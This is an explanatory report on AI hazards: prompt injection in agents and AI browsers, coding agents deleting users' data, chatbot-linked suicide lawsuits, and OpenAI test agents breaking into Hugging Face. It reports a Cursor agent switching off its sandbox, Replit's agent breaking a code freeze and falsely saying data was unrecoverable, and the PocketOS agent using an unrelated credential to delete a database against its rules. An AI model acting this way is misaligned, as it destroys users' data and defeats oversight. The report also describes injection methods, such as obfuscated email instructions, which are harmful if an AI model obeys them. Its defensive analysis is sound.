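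Gray Swan published independent results in December 2026, when it launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, but Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the tracker's low rates more credible than most. The high rates show that the danger depends heavily on which model a product uses, and an ordinary user may not know which one that is.

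A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can repeat the attack without extra effort or expense. If a hidden instruction works on one agent in a thousand and 100,000 agents read a page containing it, it will work about 100 times, and the attacker loses nothing from the failures.

### Attacks on products in use

Finished products have failed too. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to leak login details by making its requests look like part of a game (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools tested leaked data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

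Researchers at Salt Labs confirmed a more direct attack on Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account, by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Manus's protections first flagged the instructions as malicious and blocked them, but when the researchers disguised them, the agent decoded the text and ran it as computer code on its server. TechRadar reports that Manus warned the owner only after the code had run. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*, the researchers used harmless code, and Meta has since patched the flaw through its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws.

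The owner of the mailbox wouldn't have had to click a link or open an attachment. Cross notes that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak likewise let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. These cases show that the attacks can work on real products. Researchers ran the tests on Manus and the AI browsers, so the results provide little evidence of how often criminals succeed or how much victims lose.

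### Whether limits and approvals make the hazard ordinary

A sceptic can reply that the solution is standard security practice. Companies have long limited employees to the systems their work requires, and banks ask customers to confirm unusual payments. If an agent can read only what it needs and must ask before doing anything risky, a hidden instruction can do little harm. The term "confused deputy" itself comes from an older software problem.

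The NCSC largely agrees. In its advice, David C says developers should restrict what an agent can do with ordinary software rules, which don't depend on the model's judgement. He also endorses the principle that while a model is processing material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to search the user's other messages, because the stranger can't.

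This reply shows that the hazard is manageable, but it also concedes that the usual advice to internet users is not enough. Limiting an agent's privileges isn't among the five ordinary precautions, and those five do little against a hidden instruction:

| Ordinary precaution | What it does against a hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Distrust unsolicited messages | Little, since the agent reads the message and the user may never see it |
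| Check sources | Little, since the instruction may be invisible to someone who opens the page |
| Guard passwords and personal data | Helps only if the user also keeps them from the agent |
| Install updates | Fixes particular flaws, but not the underlying weakness |
| Keep backups | Restores files that the agent deletes, but can't undo a leak |

The standard remedies are also harder to apply to agents than to employees or banking apps. People want an agent to read their email and act on it, but David C's principle forbids that combination when a message comes from a stranger. According to The Record, David C acknowledged that the principle would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Giving an agent few privileges makes it safer but leaves more of the work to its owner.

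People also give approvals too readily. Gal Weizman of Forever Security examined five AI programming tools, some of which ask users to confirm that they trust a folder before the agent works in it. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), he told Help Net Security that refusing makes the tool unusable, so everyone accepts, and the question "provides zero protection to the user". Anthropic and Microsoft had cited that question when they declined his reports of security holes.

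In one of the tools, Cursor, a web page could hide a command for the agent behind an innocent-looking button. The user had to approve the command, but pressing Enter once was enough. When a sandbox (a restricted area meant to contain the agent's actions) blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw in October 2026. This case supports David C's preference for limits that the model can't change.

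Prompt injection is therefore a distinctive hazard mainly because of the remedy it needs. It also creates a danger that ordinary browsing doesn't, because an ordinary browser won't carry out a request written in plain English on a page it displays. The danger is limited to people and organisations that use AI systems to process outside material, and it grows with the access they give those systems. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe faces much less risk than someone whose agent reads every incoming email and can move money.

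### Precautions for people who use agents

The most useful precaution is to decide what an agent can access before giving it a task. An agent that compares hotel prices doesn't need a browser logged in to the user's email and bank. The user can make reading unfamiliar websites and handling private accounts separate tasks with separate access, so that instructions from a website never reach an agent that has something valuable to leak.

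Prothom Alo's *এআই ব্রাউজার, ওয়েবপেজে লুকানো নির্দেশের ফাঁদ* (roughly, "AI browsers and the trap of hidden instructions on web pages") gives Bangladeshi readers similar advice. It recommends that users approve any spending themselves, not let an AI browser visit unfamiliar sites on its own, and turn on two-factor authentication for important accounts. Two-factor authentication won't stop an agent that the user has already logged in, though.

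Approvals protect users better when they are rare and easy to check. If an agent asks permission for every click, its user will soon stop reading the requests. It is better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying, sending or deleting, and to check the details somewhere other than the agent's summary. For example, a bank's confirmation page shows who will receive the money, even if a compromised agent has named somebody else.

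## Coding agents that deleted their users' data

An AI agent can harm its user even when nobody has planted hidden instructions. Several agents have deleted their users' files or databases while doing legitimate work for them. These accidents can be compared with ordinary software failures, since programs were losing people's data long before language models existed.

### The Replit incident of July 2025

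Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service that builds software from plain-English descriptions, a practice often called vibe coding. He asked its agent to make an app for the community, and at first he was delighted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him on 17 July calling Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used".

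The next day Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live app's database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

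When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to "a catastrophic error of judgement". It also told him, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory guide described rollback as covering database changes.

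Accounts of the incident differ on two details. SaaStr says Lemkin warned about the freeze eleven times in capital letters, while The Register links the eleven warnings to a separate episode, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says he had spent 100 hours building before the deletion, so he may have lost less.

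On 20 July the agent broke a freeze again, during its first exchange with Lemkin that day. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised the same day to give every app separate databases for testing and for live use. Lemkin had not realised that one database had served both purposes until then. TechTarget reports that Masad blamed the false claim about rollbacks on the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation, which Replit then provided. The company also added a mode in which users can discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

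Replit's agent can no longer modify the live database and can only read a copy of it, according to Replit's *Development and production*. Some of its work can still affect live data, because publishing an app applies any structural changes to the test database, such as a deleted column, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves them without reading could still lose data.

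### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test system when it ran into a problem with login details. It looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. The agent's instructions prohibited irreversible commands unless someone had requested them.

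PocketOS's backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway has confirmed the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the credential on the user's computer and that nobody had told it to delete a database. He adds that Railway recovered all the data. The company keeps disaster backups at another site, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that restoring from them took about an hour. But when Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't been able to tell him whether the data could be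 recovered.

Crane says every Railway credential of this kind gave complete control, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website already allowed users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

### Worse damage from ordinary software

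These incidents alarmed the people involved, but Konstantine Arkoudas argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that conventional software errors have done far more harm than AI has. He adds that software reliability still gets little public attention. He accepts that AI differs from other software but doesn't think the difference alone justifies special alarm. He is concerned with the particular harm, whatever technology causes it.

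The British Post Office's Horizon system supports his point about scale. Errors in this accounting software, which Fujitsu supplied, made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and some went to prison. Compensation has passed £1 billion. In *The problem of AI ethics*, Benedict Evans notes that nobody responded by demanding "Database Ethics" or a regulator for SQL. He blames the institutions, which refused to acknowledge the bugs.

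No data loss caused by a coding agent comes close to that. But Arkoudas compares total harm, and ordinary software has run almost everywhere for decades, while agents with the power to change live systems are recent and were even rarer when he wrote in 2024. Cars kill far more people than parachute jumps do, but a single jump is more dangerous than a single drive. His comparison is a good reason to take bad software more seriously, but it doesn't show that handing a task to an agent is as safe as running a conventional program.

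### How an agent differs from a faulty program

A conventional program normally does the same thing whenever it receives the same input under the same conditions. An agent may not, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random. The same request can therefore lead to different commands on different runs, which makes trial runs less reassuring. An agent that does something destructive once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of getting through 20 trial runs without doing it. The difference is one of degree, since Evans describes Horizon, which was conventional software, as indeterminate and hard to diagnose too.

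An agent can also do things that nobody designed it to do. A conventional program that fails to log in usually stops and displays an error, but the PocketOS agent searched for another credential. Abdelwahab writes that agents work from an interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user meant. The possible damage then depends on everything the agent can access, and the user may not know the full extent of that access.

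Lemkin's freeze and Crane's rule against irreversible commands were both instructions in a prompt, and nothing forced the agents to obey them. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". To defend against prompt injection, the NCSC recommends limits outside the model, such as access rights. These also protect against accidents, because the database rejects a forbidden command however the agent has interpreted its task. Replit later replaced the instruction with an access right, so its agent could not repeat the deletion even if it ignored every instruction.

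Access rights help only if somebody sets them correctly, though, and at PocketOS the credential allowed the deletion. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* puts much of the blame on PocketOS, arguing that tools like Cursor ask for human approval before each action on an outside service and that people switch this protection off by adding the service to an approved list. That criticism is partly fair, but approving every action by hand removes much of the reason for using an agent.

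After an accident, the agent's explanation may also be wrong. If Lemkin had believed the claim about rollbacks, he might have given up on data he could recover. The PocketOS agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. It is safer to treat this as more generated text than as the admission of guilt that many headlines described. The agent's statements about what it did can be checked against Railway's records, but its stated reasons are much harder to verify.

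False output from computers isn't new either. People were convicted because of false output from the Horizon system. An agent adds a further danger because it answers questions fluently just when its user is deciding what to do next. Some agents do report their mistakes accurately. After deleting thousands of a developer's files, one agent told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

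### What incident counts leave out

News reports of such accidents have become common, and several organisations collect them. The security company Cyera advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker (*Agent-Inflicted Damage*). Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, but even a perfectly neutral count would not tell a user how likely an accident is. That requires a rate:

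accident rate = number of accidents ÷ number of tasks

The 188 accidents would amount to about one in 5,300 tasks if agents had performed a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they had performed a billion. Many accidents also go unreported, and if people reported only one in 100, both rates would be 100 times higher. A rising count doesn't show that agents are getting worse, because the rate halves if accidents double while use quadruples. To find the marginal risk, one would also need to know how often people make the same mistakes when they do the work themselves.

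Individual entries can mislead too. The AI Incident Database's page on SaaStr lists the Replit case under a title that ends "Loss of Production Data" and omits that Lemkin recovered the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* called the PocketOS deletion a "full data-loss event", but Railway later restored everything.

Sometimes it is unclear whether AI was responsible. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system but didn't rule out AI. A list of data deletions by AI agents may therefore be wrong whether it includes this case or omits it.

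Incident databases are still useful for learning how accidents happen. Two well-documented cases of an agent ignoring a written prohibition are enough to show that such prohibitions can fail, even if nobody knows how often.

### Backups and separate test systems

Of the five ordinary precautions, keeping backups is the one that clearly helps here. In each of the following cases, the outcome depended on whether a copy had survived:

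| Case | What the agent deleted | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database | An earlier version, which the user restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and access to its usual backups | Railway's copies at another site |
| A developer, reported in October 2026 | 48,218 working files and part of their version history | No remote copy |
| A law professor, reported in November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Copies in Dropbox |

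Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test area. The area contained 614 folders that looked normal but were links to his real files. The agent followed the links while clearing the area and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, when it was supposed to delete only some 7,300. A badly written clean-up script could have made the same mistake. The developer had a version history, but he kept it on the same computer and the deletion damaged it too.

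Even a good backup doesn't undo all the harm. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already lost a Saturday's normal business. A separate test system can prevent the loss altogether if the agent can't reach real data from it. But the developer's test area gave access to his real files, and the PocketOS agent used a credential that worked on both the test system and the live one.

Professional programmers learn to keep test and live systems apart, but vibe coding attracts people who never had that training. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, one user called the practice "second nature" to software people and said that others needed more support. In another thread, *Development Database?*, someone whose app already had real users asked what the label "Development Database" above their data meant. Even Lemkin, who had founded a community for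 software companies, didn't know that his test and live databases were the same. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to do better, so safe defaults like Replit's probably matter more than advice.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost files while using Claude for a task that didn't involve building software. He had asked it to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files because they were in Dropbox, which many people use just to sync files between devices.

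Someone in his position can give the agent a copy of the folder instead of the original, and keep a backup on an unplugged drive or in an account the agent can't open. It is worth testing the backup in advance by restoring a file from it. If an agent deletes something, the user should stop the agent and check the storage provider's instructions before accepting the agent's report that the data is gone.

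## Chatbot conversations and users in mental distress

A chatbot may do harm through what it writes, even if it has no access to anyone's files or accounts. Since 2024, several families have sued AI companies over relatives who confided in a chatbot and then died by suicide. These cases involved long personal conversations, which are an ordinary use of such products, rather than hacking or an agent misreading a task.

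The two best-known lawsuits are *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Neither appears to have produced a finding on whether a chatbot contributed to a death, so most public accounts of the conversations rest on what one side chose to quote.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later filed a *First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. By March 2025 he was allegedly spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

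According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

The family also blames decisions by OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. Days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood", never quit the conversation, and not encourage self-harm. The family says OpenAI did this to keep people engaged. The rules can be checked in the guidelines, but the motive is the family's inference. A flat refusal also has a drawback, since it ends a conversation with someone who may have confided in nobody else.

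OpenAI answered the family's lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its claim that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

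OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Much of what each side claims could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write something dangerous in between, and according to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT by April 2025. His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence that he was at risk without ChatGPT, but they also mean he would have been especially vulnerable to a harmful reply.

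San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, dated 3 February 2026, grouped the Raines' case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The Raines had opposed the grouping, and OpenAI had supported it. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

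*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits, which private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 1 December 2026). According to KQED, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

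### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that Google had hired the founders and made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company.

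In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy (2026) reports Garcia's allegations that her son's relationship with a chatbot had made him withdraw from his family and that the service did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. According to court documents, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death. That line would be harmless in most romantic fiction, but whether it was dangerous here depends on who was reading it and what he had already written.

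In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech rules out such claims against media and technology companies. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She also kept Google and the two founders in the case, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia.

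This ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot was to blame, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. No trial tested the facts, because in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle "in principle". The defendants settled four similar cases in other states at the same time. They didn't disclose the terms, and the agreements still needed court approval. A settlement is not a finding of fault, so the court in *Garcia* ruled on the law but did not determine what caused Sewell's death.

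### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Harmful online material reached distressed teenagers long before chatbots did. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in November 2017 after viewing large amounts of content about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death.

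An English inquest establishes how someone died and doesn't decide who is legally liable, but the coroner heard evidence and reached a conclusion about cause, which no court appears to have done in *Raine* or *Garcia*. The best-established case of a teenager's death linked to technology therefore involves social media, and a chatbot that contributes to a suicide would not cause a new kind of harm.

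Social media companies have also faced lawsuits over their effects on young people. Mion (2026) reports in *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction* that YouTube settled with a 15-year-old in Florida who accused the platform of harming children's mental health. Bernard and Hendrix compare the latest claims against OpenAI with those that American states brought against Meta, which settled in August 2026.

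Part of Molly's case resembles later complaints about chatbots. The platforms' software picked out some of the posts and showed them to her without her asking, and a feed that adjusts to what holds someone's attention is already personal to a degree.

### What a chatbot adds

A social media feed selects from existing posts, most of them written for a general audience, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to each message and can refer to details of the user's life. GPT-4o also had a memory feature, on by default, that saved details from earlier chats for use in later ones. The Raines allege that ChatGPT used these details to present itself as the only listener who fully knew Adam, and that it compared itself favourably with his brother.

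Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Agreement that does little damage in a conversation about recipes may be dangerous when the user believes that life is pointless or that a relative is a spy.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence in Adam's case than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after he died, and withdrew within days. The admission shows that training can produce this fault and that OpenAI's tests can miss it, but it does not show how the earlier version behaved towards him.

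OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A chatbot might point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. The complaint also cites OpenAI tests of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when the tests were conversations. If the conversations also contained harder questions, length would explain only part of the drop. Even so, the single-question test was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone who talked to it for hours.

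These exchanges are also private. Someone who writes about suicide on a public forum may get a worried reply from another member, while a chat may have no human reader. Privacy and the ability to respond could make a chatbot more dangerous than a website, but they could also make it more useful. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, perhaps because the chats are private, and a chatbot can respond by encouraging them to get help.

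No one knows how much these features matter over months. In the persuasion experiments with AI, a single chat had large effects on opinion, most of which later faded, but the experiments didn't involve daily conversations with someone in distress.

### How many users would die anyway

Even a long list of such deaths can't show that chatbots raise the risk of suicide, because some users would die by suicide whatever chatbots did. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they died at the world rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths would be:

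800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is nearly 1,400 a week. The figure is rough, because ChatGPT's users don't represent the world's population and suicide rates vary widely by age, sex and country. But even a third of that number would mean 24,000 bereaved families a year. Many could find recent chats on a relative's phone, and some of those chats would mention suicide.

The number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence of an effect. The transcripts are more informative because they record what the chatbot wrote, not only that someone used it, but they don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

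A large effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, another 720 people would die each year, scattered across many countries where suicide rates already fluctuate. A 1% decrease would save as many people, but court cases would not reflect it because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, or about 870 for every suicide that would be expected among those 800 million users in a week at the world rate.

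People who are already in distress may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and always available, so the 1.2 million figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made these people suicidal. The same person may also be counted in many different weeks. Rare events are also hard to count. If OpenAI's detection software wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 users, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the total.

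The estimate is more useful for showing how much the quality of ChatGPT's replies matters. If it answered only 1% of these people badly, that would be 12,000 people a week. A small improvement in its replies could also help many people.

A civil court has the narrower task of deciding whether a product contributed to a particular death. A jury might be able to do that from one person's history and transcripts, without knowing how chatbots affect users in general. But even a single event can be hard to judge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. He had also been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, partly because what caused her death and what caused his are not necessarily the same question,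 according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### Trials in which chatbots helped

Researchers normally establish cause by assigning people to groups at random, but they can't realistically do that for suicide. At the world rate, about nine people in a group of 100,000 would die by suicide in a year, too few to detect even a doubling reliably, and no ethics committee would approve a trial that set out to cause harm. Studies measure symptoms and loneliness instead.

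The most encouraging result comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

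That is a substantial benefit, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of the difference may come from hope or attention. The team had also trained Therabot on expert-written dialogues, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger. The result shows that a chatbot can help people with mental illness under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot.

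*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The YouTube comparison is especially relevant because watching videos is a fair example of ordinary internet use. However, relief felt right after a chat may not last, and a chatbot that eases loneliness could also reduce the urge to find other company.

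*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a four-week study of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

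Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 20,000 people and found that daily users of AI had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This does not show that AI use causes depression, because people who are depressed may spend more time with chatbots.

The trsial findings and the claims in the lawsuits can both be true. If a chatbot helped most people and gravely harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 1% chance of including anyone it harmed, and the trial's average result would still look good. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people gravely harmed. The better evidence suggests a modest benefit for typical users over short periods, but no study has measured the effect on the small group most at risk.

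### Third-party content or a defective product

The lawsuits also test whether the law treats a chatbot like a website. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts something dangerous on a forum, the law generally protects the forum's owner but not the stranger.

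No other person writes a chatbot's replies. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* asks whether a developer can claim to be a neutral publisher when its own system produces the words. The argument for protection is that the model learned from text other people wrote. That argument would be strongest if the chatbot quoted a web page word for word, and is much weaker when it writes something new that refers to a user's family. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now target design features rather than particular words.

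The alternative is to treat the chatbot as a product. In most of the United States, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines make this claim, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

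In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech, although the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling doesn't bind the California court hearing *Raine*, and no appeal court will review it because the case settled. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", and strict liability normally applies only to products.

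According to National Law Review, winning this point would decide the cases. That seems too strong for *Raine*, because the family also accuses OpenAI of negligence, and people can sue over a negligent service. The family would then have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under either theory, they must also show that ChatGPT contributed to the death. That is the hardest question, and a ruling on what a chatbot is would not settle it.

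Some legal claims may not require proof of what caused any one death. Bernard and Hendrix report that on 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it mainly of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not. A state might win such a case by showing what the company knew and what it told parents.

Other plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have acted on what users typed. The company faces suits over a mass shooting in Canada. In November 2026, it told a federal court that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. A company whose software processes every message to answer it has a harder time claiming that nobody knew about a threat than a website owner who never reads private messages, although processing a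 threat is different from a person understanding it.

If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will be liable for what their chatbots say in a way that websites aren't for what their users post. The legal remedy would then differ from that for other internet hazards, even if the harm is not new.

### Precautions for distressed users and their families

Ordinary online precautions were not designed for conversations between a chatbot and a user in mental distress. The user starts the conversation, so there is no unsolicited message to distrust. Checking sources helps with a false claim about medicine but not with a reply that endorses someone's despair. Passwords, updates and backups don't help either. People in a crisis are also the least able to judge calmly what they are reading.

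Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots in late 2025. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects distress. Parents do not receive an alert when the system misses signs of distress, and none of the studies above tested whether these measures prevent deaths.

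Parents who know that a child uses a chatbot for homework may not realise that the child has also started confiding in it, as the Raines say happened with their son. They may want to ask what else the child talks to it about. Long, late and secretive sessions are a better warning sign than chatbot use itself, since nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites.

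A chatbot shouldn't be the only source of support for someone who is thinking about suicide. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 to reach a trained counsellor at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.

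## AI agents under test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and Hugging Face had no part in their task. By contrast, the hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 chose the targets themselves, and the coding agents that deleted data harmed only the people they worked for. OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until nine days after it began.

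The details come mainly from two reports from August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning each agent wrote out as it worked.

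That was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI was also allowed to remove non-public information from their report, though they say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it obtained the flag in any other way. But some of the weaknesses can't be exploited. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

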